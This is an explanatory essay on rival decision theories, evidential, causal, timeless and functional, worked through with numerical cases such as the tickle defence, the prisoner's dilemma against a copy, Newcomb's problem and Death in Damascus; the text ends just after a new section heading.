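Jeffrey's theory treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions, which can be true or false. An agent believes each proposition to some degree and finds it desirable to some degree. The desirability of "I kiss the baby" is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is given that the politician kisses the baby. It therefore measures how much he would welcome the news that he kisses the baby.

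This average has the advantage of being partition invariant, so Jeffrey does not need a rule like Lewis's, which allows only dependency hypotheses as states.

A greater advantage is that the agent needs no beliefs about causes. Philosophers have never agreed on what causation is, and some distrust any notion that can't be defined in terms of what we observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey's own motive was simplicity. If degrees of belief and desires are enough to explain rational choice, a theory of it doesn't need causation.

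Isaacs and Levinstein reject evidential decision theory, but they also give a natural justification for its calculation. Someone who wants to know how well things will go if she does A should consider only the possibilities in which she does A. The probability of a past fact among those possibilities is its probability given A.

Some philosophers think neither theory is right in every case. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, accepts that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, but he thinks examples devised by Arif Ahmed support the evidential theory. On his account, we judge an act by the possible worlds where the agent does it and every fact her decision doesn't causally affect is the same as in the actual world.

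### Managing the news

In 1981 Lewis accused evidential decision theorists of "an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, on the evidential figures, the politician should kiss the baby as long as doing so lowers his utility by less than 60. He could therefore give up more than half the value of winning to get encouraging evidence about a fact that was settled at his birth.

Lewis also said that evidential decision theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Ahmed thinks this insult would fit only a theory that recommended taking a pill to make yourself believe you are likeable. An evidential decision theorist would not pay for such a pill, because taking it is no evidence that he is likeable.

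Lewis was writing about Newcomb's problem, which Isaacs and Levinstein consider a poor test of the charge. Functional decision theorists also take one box, but not to get good news. The politician's problem is a better test because functional decision theorists refuse to kiss the baby.

The argument from winnings doesn't help evidential decision theorists here either. Suppose 200 politicians follow evidential decision theory and 200 follow causal decision theory, and 100 in each group are likeable. If everyone in the first group kisses babies and everyone in the second refuses, 100 politicians win in each group. The kissers get an average payoff of 49, compared with 50 for the others.

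But this comparison also casts doubt on the 80% figure. If every politician in the first group kisses babies, whether or not he is likeable, then a kiss from one of them is no evidence that he is likeable. So a politician who knows that his theory will determine what he does should apparently not use the 80% and 20% figures. They fit an overall 50% chance of being likeable only if he thinks he is equally likely to kiss and not to kiss. If he were certain to kiss, they would imply an overall chance of 80%.

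An evidential decision theorist can welcome this objection. If kissing the baby is no evidence of likeability once the politician knows how he is deciding, then evidential decision theory also gives 49 for kissing and 50 for not kissing, so it recommends not kissing. The act would remain evidence only if likeability affected his choice in some way he hadn't taken into account.

### The tickle defence

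Ellery Eells developed this thought in the early 1980s, and Terry Horgan and Huw Price made similar points. Suppose likeability leads to kissing only by causing an urge, or "tickle", that the politician can feel. Once he has noticed whether he feels the urge, he learns nothing more about his type from kissing the baby. Philosophers say the urge *screens off* the kiss from likeability, meaning that the probability that he is likeable, given the urge, is the same whether or not he kisses the baby.

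Suppose there are 1,600 politicians, half of them likeable. 90% of the likeable ones feel the urge to kiss the baby, as do 10% of the others. 7 in 8 of those who feel the urge kiss the baby, as do 1 in 8 of those who don't.

| | Kiss the baby | Don't kiss |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 630 of 700 are likeable (90%) | 90 of 100 are likeable (90%) |
| Don't feel it | 10 of 100 are likeable (10%) | 70 of 700 are likeable (10%) |
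| All politicians | 640 of 800 are likeable (80%) | 160 of 800 are likeable (20%) |

The bottom row contains the original figures, but kissing makes no difference to the probability in either of the rows above it. A politician who feels the urge but still minds the mess has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 if he kisses the baby and 90 if he doesn't. For one who doesn't feel the urge, the figures are 9 and 10. Under evidential decision theory, he should not kiss the baby in either case, and he needs no beliefs about causes to reach that answer.

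People don't always feel an urge that reveals the hidden cause of their act, but Eells argued that a rational agent can always rely on knowledge of her own beliefs and desires instead. A hidden cause can make her choose an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Her knowledge of them, which Eells called a *metatickle*, therefore screens off the act from the hidden cause. Eells applied the argument to Newcomb's problem too, and concluded that an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes. So evidential decision theorists who use his defence to answer Lewis's charge must give up the one-boxers' winnings.

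Lewis replied that the defence works only for people who are fully rational and know their own minds. A theory of choice should also apply to someone who can't quite tell how strong his desires are, or whose desires aren't the only influence on his choices. For such a person, the defence can fail even if he has very little doubt about his desires. Suppose a politician is 90% sure that he feels the urge. On the figures in the table, his probability of being likeable is 88.75% given that he kisses the baby and 55% given that he doesn't, so evidential decision theory still recommends kissing. He must be more than 99.8% sure of the urge before the theory recommends against it.

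Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. If she doubts that she maximises expected utility, she can still learn something about herself, and so about the prediction, from her choice. Eells answered with a version in which she learns about herself as she deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that this version still doesn't make the two theories agree in every case, and that when the evidential theory recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reason. The politician should skip the kiss and keep his suit clean because kissing won't help him, whether or not he has noticed an urge to kiss.

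### Deliberating until the evidence runs out

Eells's later version requires an account of how deliberation changes an agent's beliefs, and Brian Skyrms found a difficulty with the most obvious one. Suppose the woman in Newcomb's problem starts out undecided. At each moment, she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently has the higher evidential expected utility. Skyrms assumed that her choice gives her less and less evidence about the box as she approaches certainty about what she will do.

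At first one-boxing looks much better, so she moves towards it. It keeps looking better until the probability of a full box is only 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. At that point the two acts have the same expected utility, because a 0.001 chance of $1,000,000 is worth the $1,000 in the transparent box. She stops there, almost sure that she will take one box, although Eells had said that she would take both.

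Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that an agent facing Newcomb's problem has no reason to stop deliberating when the two acts are tied. Her choice is still slightly informative about the box, so she may still have something to learn about herself. He therefore lets the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other. Once the gap between them falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes better and she starts to favour it. In his model she becomes certain to take both boxes from almost any starting point, although she may lean towards one box for a while. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) extends Huttegger's framework to another famous case.

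Huttegger accepts that the woman's choice may remain informative even after she deliberates, if she believes that the predictor knows something about her decision-making that she can't discover by reflection. She may then take one box. He says that in this case she doesn't expect to act with *integrity*, which means choosing based only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts.

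He thinks it reasonable to compare decision theories at their best, with agents who can fully apply them. That is a fair way to compare ideals, but Lewis asked what to advise people who can't. Under evidential decision theory, a politician who suspects that his inborn charm affects what he does in ways he can't detect should still kiss the baby, even though kissing would do him no good.

### Leaving the computer alone

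Two recent papers present cases against evidential decision theory that are meant to avoid the tickle defence. Vassend considers someone whose computer usually works but sometimes freezes. She has no technical skill, and there is no repair shop nearby. She believes that leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work, and that any attempt to repair it will make it less likely to work. So she should leave it alone, even if she can't put exact numbers on the risks.

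Vassend's model explains how any repair could make things worse. For example, a valve might open and close in response to a hidden pressure, and a machine might work only when the valve's position matches that pressure. If the pressure is equally likely to be high or low, and the valve follows it 95% of the time, the machine works 95% of the time. Forcing the valve open or shut breaks the connection, so the machine works only half the time.

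He argues that an evidential decision theorist can't accept both of the owner's beliefs. Suppose the computer has frozen about once every three weeks, so she gives it a 2/3 chance of getting through next week. If leaving it alone makes no difference, its chance given that she leaves it alone is also 2/3. Suppose its chance given that she tries a repair is 1/3. Her overall probability must be a weighted average of these two, so it is below her original 2/3 if there is any chance that she will try a repair. If she thinks she is as likely to try a repair as not, it is 1/2. This problem doesn't come from a hidden common cause, so noticing a tickle can't remove it.

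A causal decision theorist can keep two sets of probabilities, one describing the computer by itself and one describing it after she has interfered. Leaving it alone is the act that makes the two sets the same.

An evidential decision theorist can answer that leaving the computer alone is good news. The owner's overall probability should be lower than 2/3 because she might try to repair it, and the theory still tells her to leave it alone. Vassend accepts that this is the right advice, but he objects that she can no longer base her probability on the computer's past record without first asking what she will do. This seems a minor drawback, since a computer that an amateur may soon take apart is less reliable than its record suggests. His proof also works only if there is some chance that she will attempt a repair. If she is certain to leave the computer alone, she can hold both beliefs without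 contradiction.

### Paying for false alarms

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which evidential decision theory's advice is much harder to defend. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a light on two occasions. The light is 90% reliable, showing green for heads and red for tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red on any later occasion, however the coin landed. The kidnappers erase his memory after each occasion, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

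Paying can't affect the coin. To work out what he would learn from paying, we can imagine 1,000 prisoners, 500 for each result, and count the red lights they see.

| | Red lights seen after heads | Red lights seen after tails | Chance of torture, given a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who don't pay | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| Prisoners who pay | 145 | 945 | 86.7% |

Paying adds 45 red lights to each column. These are false alarms for prisoners who will go free, so they make a red light slightly weaker evidence of torture. If John cares enough about torture, he should therefore pay according to evidential decision theory. But 500 of the 1,000 prisoners are tortured whether they pay or not, so causal and functional decision theorists both tell him to keep his dollar.

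The argument from winnings counts against the evidential theory here, because payers suffer just as much torture as non-payers and have less money. The tickle defence doesn't help the theory, because John's payment is evidence of what he does on the other occasion when he sees red, and no feeling he notices beforehand can replace the choice itself as evidence.

John does not know which occasion this is, and some philosophers would object that he therefore learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. His chance of torture would then be about 84% whether he pays or not, and evidential decision theory would not recommend paying. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this objection by adding a second coin toss that makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and all the main views about this kind of uncertainty give the figures of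 90% and 86.7%. They also suggest replacing the memory loss with a twin who is sure to make the same choice.

An evidential decision theorist could still avoid this objection by requiring choices to be *ratifiable*, a condition Jeffrey introduced in 1983. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best on the assumption that the agent has decided on it. If John assumes that he has decided to pay whenever he sees red, handing over this particular dollar gives him no further good news, so paying is plausibly not ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein reject the condition because in some problems no act satisfies it, which would leave the agent with no permissible choice.

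## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy: how timeless decision theory works

Isaacs and Levinstein suggested replacing John's memory loss with a twin who is sure to choose as he does. Such a twin also makes it easy to see how timeless decision theory works. Suppose a woman and her copy sit in separate rooms, and each must press one of two buttons, marked "cooperate" and "defect". They choose once, they can't communicate, and neither cares what the other gets. The table gives the woman's utilities, and her copy's are the mirror image.

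| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting dominates, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But if both players defect they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

Suppose first that the copy is imperfect, and the two players make the same choice 90% of the time. An evidential decision theorist gives cooperating an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so she cooperates. She would cooperate whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

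A causal decision theorist uses the same probability q that the copy will cooperate when she evaluates each act. Cooperating has an expected utility of 3q, and defecting has 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, so she defects whatever q is.

Now suppose that the copy is exact. A timeless decision theorist thinks that she and her copy will either both cooperate or both defect, because they share the same reasoning. She gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so she cooperates.

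Lewis argued in 1979 that this game is a form of Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with payoffs of $1,000,000, $0, $1,001,000 and $1,000. The table is then the same as Newcomb's, with the copy's choice in place of the predictor's.

People rarely have to make choices against copies of themselves, but MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, expect AI systems to face such choices more often, because others can duplicate or inspect their code. A causal decision theorist would advise a language model to defect against another instance of itself, even if the model knew that most instances choose alike.

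### Two calculators

Against an exact copy, an evidential decision theorist also compares 3 with 1. Timeless decision theory links the two choices for a different reason. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains that reason with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, which are both about to work out 678 × 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone you trust tells you the answer is either 669186 or 669168.

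You might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669186, and another $1 for one that wins $10 if the calculator on Neptune shows 669168. But you wouldn't pay 10 cents for a ticket that wins $100 only if both happen. If the displays were independent, that ticket would have a 1/4 chance of winning and would be worth $25.

Seeing one calculator's display helps you predict the other's because both are doing the same arithmetic and you are still uncertain of the answer. No signal can pass between them in time to link the displays. They may have come from the same factory, but you already know the exact state of each machine, so knowing its history wouldn't help you predict what it will show. By contrast, if you knew exactly how each of two dice had left the hand, neither result would help you predict the other.

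Yudkowsky represents this uncertainty in a causal graph, like the one Vassend drew for the smoking gene. He adds a point, or *node*, for the unknown product, with arrows to both displays. With this node, someone who reads one display, or does the multiplication by hand, correctly updates her expectations about the other display. Yudkowsky does not claim that arithmetic acts on the machines.

### Setting the output

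Yudkowsky then treats a decision as the output of a computation. The inputs to the woman's computation are her beliefs and desires, and the output is her choice. Given those inputs, only one output is possible, just as 678 × 987 has only one product, but she doesn't know what it is until she finishes deliberating. Her copy is carrying out the same computation, so the graph for their game needs a node for its output, with arrows to both acts.

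| Node | Has arrows from | Value if the output is "cooperate" | Value if the output is "defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the computation | nothing | cooperate | defect |
| Her act | the output | cooperate | defect |
| Her copy's act | the output | cooperate | defect |
| Her payoff | both acts | 3 | 1 |

To evaluate cooperating, she sets the output node to "cooperate" and follows the arrows to see what changes. Everything the arrows don't reach keeps its old probability. Vassend did the same with the choice to smoke, deleting the arrow into it and setting its value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this operation and called it an *intervention*. The timeless decision theorist then uses the resulting probabilities as P_A(O) in the formula that all three theories share. She does the same for defecting, and her computation outputs the act with the higher total. A causal decision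 theorist can use the same graph and the same sum, but she sets the node for her own act. This removes the arrow from the output to her act, so the copy still cooperates with probability q and defecting has the higher total.

The woman can work out what would follow from her own computation's output without circularity, because she needs only a node that stands for the output and doesn't have to know its value. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows how to build a program that contains an accurate representation of itself.

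The method can handle imperfect copies if we say why the choices sometimes differ. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the other player runs the woman's computation and a 20% chance that he tosses a coin. Their choices then match 90% of the time. Against a coin-tosser, cooperating yields 1.5 on average and defecting yields 3. So cooperating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7, and defecting has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The evidential calculation gives the same values.

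Suppose instead that the players reason differently, and their choices match 90% of the time only because someone has slipped them both the same drug, which makes people either trusting or suspicious. As with the politician's likeability, the woman's reasoning doesn't influence the hidden cause, so a timeless decision theorist compares 3q with 1 + 4q and defects. The evidential figures are still 2.7 and 1.4, unless she can feel the drug working and use the tickle defence.

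Yudkowsky uses a version of the smoking lesion as his example of a correlation to ignore. Chewing gum protects against fatal throat abscesses, but a gene makes people prone to abscesses and also inclined to chew. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die.

In Yudkowsky's graph, the gene determines which of two computations a person runs, but no arrow goes from a computation's output back to the gene. Someone who thinks she has a 50% chance of carrying the gene therefore calculates a 48.5% risk if she chews gum and a 55% risk if she doesn't, so she chews. Yudkowsky argues that the evidential decision theorist is inconsistent because, when she thinks "if I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene", she imagines a different output for herself but not for the other people who carry the gene and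 run the same computation.

### Newcomb's problem on the same graph

For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky imagines a person, Andy, who exists as a computer program. The predictor copies Andy and his surroundings at 7 a.m., has the copy make the choice, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. The real Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The node for the output of Andy's computation has arrows to his own choice and to the simulated choice, which has an arrow to the contents of the box. If we set the output to "one box", the simulated Andy takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box, and the real Andy gets $1,000,000. If we set it to "both boxes", he gets only $1,000, so he chooses one box.

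In most versions of the problem, the predictor is reliable but does not run an exact copy. For these, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. With the 99% predictor, this gives an expected $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same figures that evidential decision theory gives.

Yudkowsky points the arrow from Andy to the predictor because a change in Andy's computation would change the prediction, but not the other way round. He admits that the arrow is "somewhat ad-hoc". The two computations are different, so the link between their outputs is a mathematical relation, which causal graphs were not made to represent. Still, a quick computation can reliably give the same answer as a slow one. Gauss, for example, is supposed to have found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 as a schoolboy without adding them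 one by one.

Yudkowsky's argument for using this graph begins with Bob, a causal decision theorist who watches other people play. Whenever Bob sees a player take one box, he correctly expects it to be full. On his own turn, he removes the arrow he relied on for those predictions and concludes that his box will be empty even if he takes only that one. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. If the predictor simulates Bob exactly, Bob is also imagining a world in which one computation has two different outputs.

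Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything impossible. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we consider a scenario where her decision function outputs one-boxing. This reply is harder to apply to an exact copy, because if the woman's function outputs "cooperate" and her copy runs the same function, the copy must cooperate too. But a causal decision theorist could imagine a fault in one of the two brains, which is possible even though the woman is sure there isn't one. So causal and timeless decision theorists disagree about whether she should evaluate an act by imagining a world that she is sure is not her own.

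Yudkowsky accepts that timeless decision theorists imagine impossible worlds too. The woman's computation can have only one output, so she imagines an impossible world whenever she considers a different output. But he says she doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible, whereas Bob can see that his is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky also argues that only a timeless decision theorist's predictions pass the obvious test of trying the other option once. If Bob took one box out of curiosity, the predictor would have foreseen it and he would find a million dollars, though he had calculated that the box would be empty. Yudkowsky has the causal decision theorist reply that the proper test is for some force the predictor couldn't foresee to press the one-box button for Bob, who would then get nothing. Each side's test assumes its own reading of "if I took one box", so neither should persuade the other.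 Yudkowsky concedes that no observation can refute any of the three theories, because they disagree only about the results of choices that nobody makes.

### What functional decision theory changed

Yudkowsky described his procedure informally and left the formal version for later. In functional decision theory, he and Soares gave an equation and a more general account of how a choice is linked to copies or predictions of it. They say that the behaviour of two physical systems *subjunctively depends* on the same function when both systems compute it.

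Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on its output both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. A functional decision theorist uses subjunctive dependence to determine which facts to hold fixed.

If P is her beliefs, G is a graph of these dependencies and x is what she has observed, the rule is to choose the act A that maximises

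EU(A) is the expected utility, calculated from P and G, when the output of her decision function for the inputs P, G and x is set to A.

She uses the observation x here only as an input, to pick out which output she supposes to be different. A causal decision theorist would also update her beliefs on x. The difference doesn't matter in this game, because the players see nothing relevant before they choose, but it matters a great deal in the later case of the bomb in plain view.

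MacDermott and colleagues distinguish six decision theories by how they calculate expected utility. Evidential theories condition on the choice, as one would on a piece of news. Causal theories intervene in an ordinary causal model, and functional theories intervene in a "logical-causal model", a graph like Yudkowsky's. Each kind can be "updateful", evaluating an act in the light of what the agent has seen, or "updateless", evaluating a whole policy without that information.

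| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Game with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | condition on the act | one box | cooperate |
| CDT | intervene on the act in a causal model | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | intervene on the act in a logical-causal model | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | condition on the policy | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | intervene on the policy in a causal model | one box | defect |
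| FDT | intervene on the policy in a logical-causal model | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT is the only one of the six that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also defects in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. MacDermott and colleagues treat the prediction in Newcomb's problem as a physical effect of the player's policy, so changing the policy also changes what is in the box. In their prisoner's dilemma, the players are programs with identical source code, but each machine turns that code into a policy separately. Changing the policy on one machine doesn't change it on the other. We can make both programs cooperate only by supposing that the code leads to a different policy wherever it runs.

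Someone who evaluates policies can therefore justify taking one box by appealing only to physical causes. She can't justify cooperating with a copy that way, so the prisoner's dilemma is a better test of whether logical dependence should matter.

### Supposing that a computation had another output

If the woman's computation outputs "cooperate", it does so by mathematical necessity. Asking what would follow if it output "defect" is like asking what would follow if 678 × 987 were 669168 instead of 669186. Philosophers call sentences whose "if" clause is impossible *counterpossibles*, and have no agreed account of how to reason with them.

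Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt that functional decision theorists can do without one. His first is that mathematicians make impossible suppositions only to refute them. They suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if we reason in this way from "the computation outputs 'defect'", we can derive that the copy defects, but also that it cooperates and that 0 = 1. Defecting then has no definite expected utility.

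He also doubts that the woman's beliefs would remain coherent. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while she supposes that her computation outputs "defect". But that arithmetic implies that it doesn't, so her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability.

This casts doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers functional decision theory too. The theorem shows that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility, but Schwarz points out that it assumes coherent probabilities under each supposition.

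His third worry is whether the woman, when she supposes that her function gives a different output in this game, should also suppose different outputs in other games. For example, she might be playing a stranger who is sure to defect, so that cooperating would lower her payoff by 1, while a copy of her plays a different game on her behalf and will earn her an extra 2 if it cooperates. If the two outputs change together, she should cooperate with the stranger for the sake of the other game, but the theory so far doesn't settle whether they do.

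Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the gap but call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although that may well be impossible. People also notice when others are predicting them and take this into account, so workable methods must exist. A functional decision theorist only has to know how predictions and copies of her choice would change, which doesn't require a complete theory of impossible suppositions.

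The comparison with the twin prime conjecture works best for someone who doesn't yet know what she will choose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a functional decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem to be almost certain that she will take one box, but she must still work out what would happen if she took both. Mathematical practice helps her less here, because when mathematicians suppose a statement they know is false, they usually do so only to derive a contradiction.

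The graph is a better reply to Schwarz's first worry. On the equation above, the woman sets one node and changes only what its arrows lead to. She does not deduce everything that follows from her supposition, so the contradiction can't spread. But this method needs a graph, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given. They say that finding out how to draw one from observation and experiment may be the theory's largest open problem.

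MacDermott and colleagues explain why this problem is harder than its counterparts in the other theories. An evidential decision theorist can get her probabilities by watching similar people choose. A causal decision theorist can assign acts to similar people at random, as in a medical trial, provided that no predictor can foresee the assignments. A timeless decision theorist needs to know what the world would be like if a piece of code gave a different result wherever it ran, and no known experiment would show this.

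With an exact copy, it is at least obvious which arrows to draw, if one draws any. The gap matters more when the players are only somewhat alike. Suppose two strangers learned decision theory from the same textbook and match 90% of the time. If they count as running the same computation with occasional slips, the woman should compare 2.7 with 1.4 and cooperate. But if their computations are separate and just tend to agree, she should perhaps compare 3q with 1 + 4q and defect. She can't apply the theory until someone specifies how similar two computations must be for the output of one to vary with the output of the other.

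Schwarz wonders why functional decision theorists suppose something impossible. The woman could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this game, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reject it because a predictor responds to the function the agent actually uses, so she must still imagine what he would have predicted if that function had behaved differently. The same problem arises with the copy, because supposing that the woman is a cooperator doesn't make her copy one. We could suppose that both are cooperators without imagining anything impossible, but we would still need a rule for deciding who else to include.

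### Causal or evidential foundations

Defenders of the theory disagree about how to fill the gap. Many see functional decision theory as a causal theory with the intervention at a different point. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a cousin of causal decision theory, and MacDermott and colleagues define it as a version of causal decision theory that chooses policies and uses a logical notion of causation. On this view, the theory lacks an account of logical causation to match Pearl's account of physical causation.

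Schwarz thinks the resemblance between functional and causal decision theory causes confusion. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper already evaluated an act by what would happen if the agent did it. If functional decision theorists mean the same thing, they have a special case of causal decision theory and an implausible view about what such English sentences mean. When a box in front of you is empty and you can't affect its contents, it is natural to say that you would get an empty box if you took it. He recommends that they drop claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and speak only of what would happen if their theory recommended something different.

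Wei Dai, who proposed a related theory called updateless decision theory in 2009, has preferred to look for an evidential foundation. While the woman is unsure what her computation will output, she can condition on each possibility. The probability that her exact copy defects, given that their shared computation outputs "defect", is 1, and she needs no counterpossible to work this out. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the hope of building functional decision theory this way, but say that nobody has yet defined conditional probabilities that work with false logical sentences.

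MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. Updateless EDT uses only ordinary conditional probabilities, and it seems to differ from functional decision theory only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined. John would also keep his dollar in the false-alarm case if he followed updateless EDT, because before he sees any light, a policy of paying whenever he sees red is no evidence about how the coin landed.

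The case of the politician and the baby is harder. If likeable politicians tend to have a different policy about babies from other politicians, then having that policy is evidence of being likeable, and updateless EDT still recommends the kiss. Someone who wants to cooperate with copies but not kiss the baby must therefore either rely on the tickle defence or find an account of logical dependence.

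### Whether cooperating is the right answer

Even with such an account, Schwarz would not accept the theory's advice. He thinks the woman should defect, because her copy's choice is not up to her. He agrees that people who cooperate in this game do better than those who defect. But like defenders of two-boxing, he denies that this shows which choice is rational. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

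He also doubts that functional decision theorists always do better on average. Suppose a functional decision theorist is deciding whether to have children, and knows that they would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory's output were "don't", he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children. A causal decision theorist in his position takes his existence for granted, stays childless and has a much better life.

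In a comment on Schwarz's essay, a reader called artifax objected that the story makes no sense if every generation is certain to reason alike. The grandfather must have had the same reason to have children as the father, and so on back to some first ancestor who had no such reason and would have stayed childless. If the father only probably reasoned the same way, artifax argued, the theory still helps by making the man more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he had always meant the uncertain version and could see no meaningful statistical sense in which functional decision theorists do better in it.

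Schwarz suggests another way to get cooperation, by changing what the players want. If the woman cares about her copy's payoff as much as her own, her utility is the sum of the two.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating now dominates, so a causal decision theorist will cooperate without thinking about computations. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares about others. This may explain why evolution could favour cooperation among people who follow causal decision theory. But it doesn't settle what two selfish copies should do, because changing the utilities changes the game. It also doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where his agent would still take both boxes, though he thinks such situations practically never arise.

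## Death in Damascus: when causal probabilities shift during the choice

In the cases so far, causal decision theory's advice has not depended on what the agent expects to do. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 however likely the opaque box is to be full, and defecting is better however likely the copy is to cooperate. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper described a case in which the advice does depend on what the agent expects to do.

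A man in Damascus has an appointment with Death at midnight. He can stay or travel to Aleppo, and he will live if Death waits in the other city. Death picked a city yesterday by predicting where the man would be, and Death's predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever city people choose. Surviving is worth 1,000 to the man and dying is worth 0.

Nothing he does now can move Death, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability that Death is in Aleppo for both acts. But that probability depends on what the man expects to do, because he knows how good the predictions are. If he thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability x, his probability that Death is there is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), which is 0.01 + 0.98x. The causal expected utilities are therefore:

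- going to Aleppo: 1,000 × (0.99 − 0.98x) = 990 − 980x
- staying in Damascus: 1,000 × (0.01 + 0.98x) = 10 + 980x

| His probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 745 | 255 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 255 | 745 |
| 1 | 10 | 990 |

The more he leans towards one city, the better the other looks. The two values are equal when 990 − 980x = 10 + 980x, which gives x = 0.5. At any other value of x, the theory recommends the city he thinks he is less likely to choose. If he accepts the advice and becomes confident that he will follow it, the advice reverses. Philosophers call this *decision instability*.

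Evidential and timeless decision theory avoid this trouble because the expected utilities they assign stay the same while the man deliberates. For an evidential decision theorist, he has a 1% chance of surviving given that he goes to Aleppo, and the same chance given that he stays in Damascus, so each city is worth 10. A timeless decision theorist supposes that the man's computation outputs "Aleppo", and the prediction changes with it 99% of the time. She also gets 10 for each city.

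Suppose that travelling to Aleppo reduces his utility by 1. Evidential and timeless decision theorists compare 9 for leaving with 10 for staying, and conclude that he should stay. On the causal calculation, Aleppo is worth 989 − 980x, so the balance point moves only to about 0.4995. If he is sure he will stay, he should, on the causal theory, be willing to give up as much as 980 units of utility to leave, even though 99 in every 100 people who make the journey meet Death in Aleppo.

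Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, think problems like this one are fatal to causal decision theory, and propose functional decision theory instead. A causal decision theorist can answer that if the man were certain to stay, Death would almost certainly be in Damascus, and a trip to Aleppo would save his life. Going to Aleppo is good advice for someone who believes he will stay, but he can't keep believing that once he decides to go.

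### The psychopath button

Most people have no strong opinion about which city the man should choose, but in a case Andy Egan published in 2007, one option seems plainly foolish. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them gone, but he very much wants to live, and he thinks only a psychopath would be likely to press the button. Plommer (2015) assigns numbers to the case in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*.

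| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −100 | 10 |
| Don't push | 0 | 0 |

Paul thinks he has a 5% chance of being a psychopath if he doesn't push the button and a 95% chance if he does. The evidential expected utility of pushing is 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5, so he shouldn't push under evidential decision theory. But pushing can't turn him into a psychopath. If he starts out confident that he isn't one and uses 5% for both acts, the causal expected utility of pushing is 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5. Pushing then seems to be the right choice under causal decision theory, although someone who pushes is very probably about to die.

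Egan concluded that causal decision theory is false, though he had no replacement for it. According to *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), the button became the most prominent of the cases that renewed philosophers' doubts about the causal theory. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that anyone who still accepts the theory despite Newcomb's problem has no new reason to abandon it here. But in Newcomb's problem the causal calculation still favours taking both boxes after someone has decided to take them, whereas once Paul has decided to push, it favours not pushing.

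### Using what you know about your own choice

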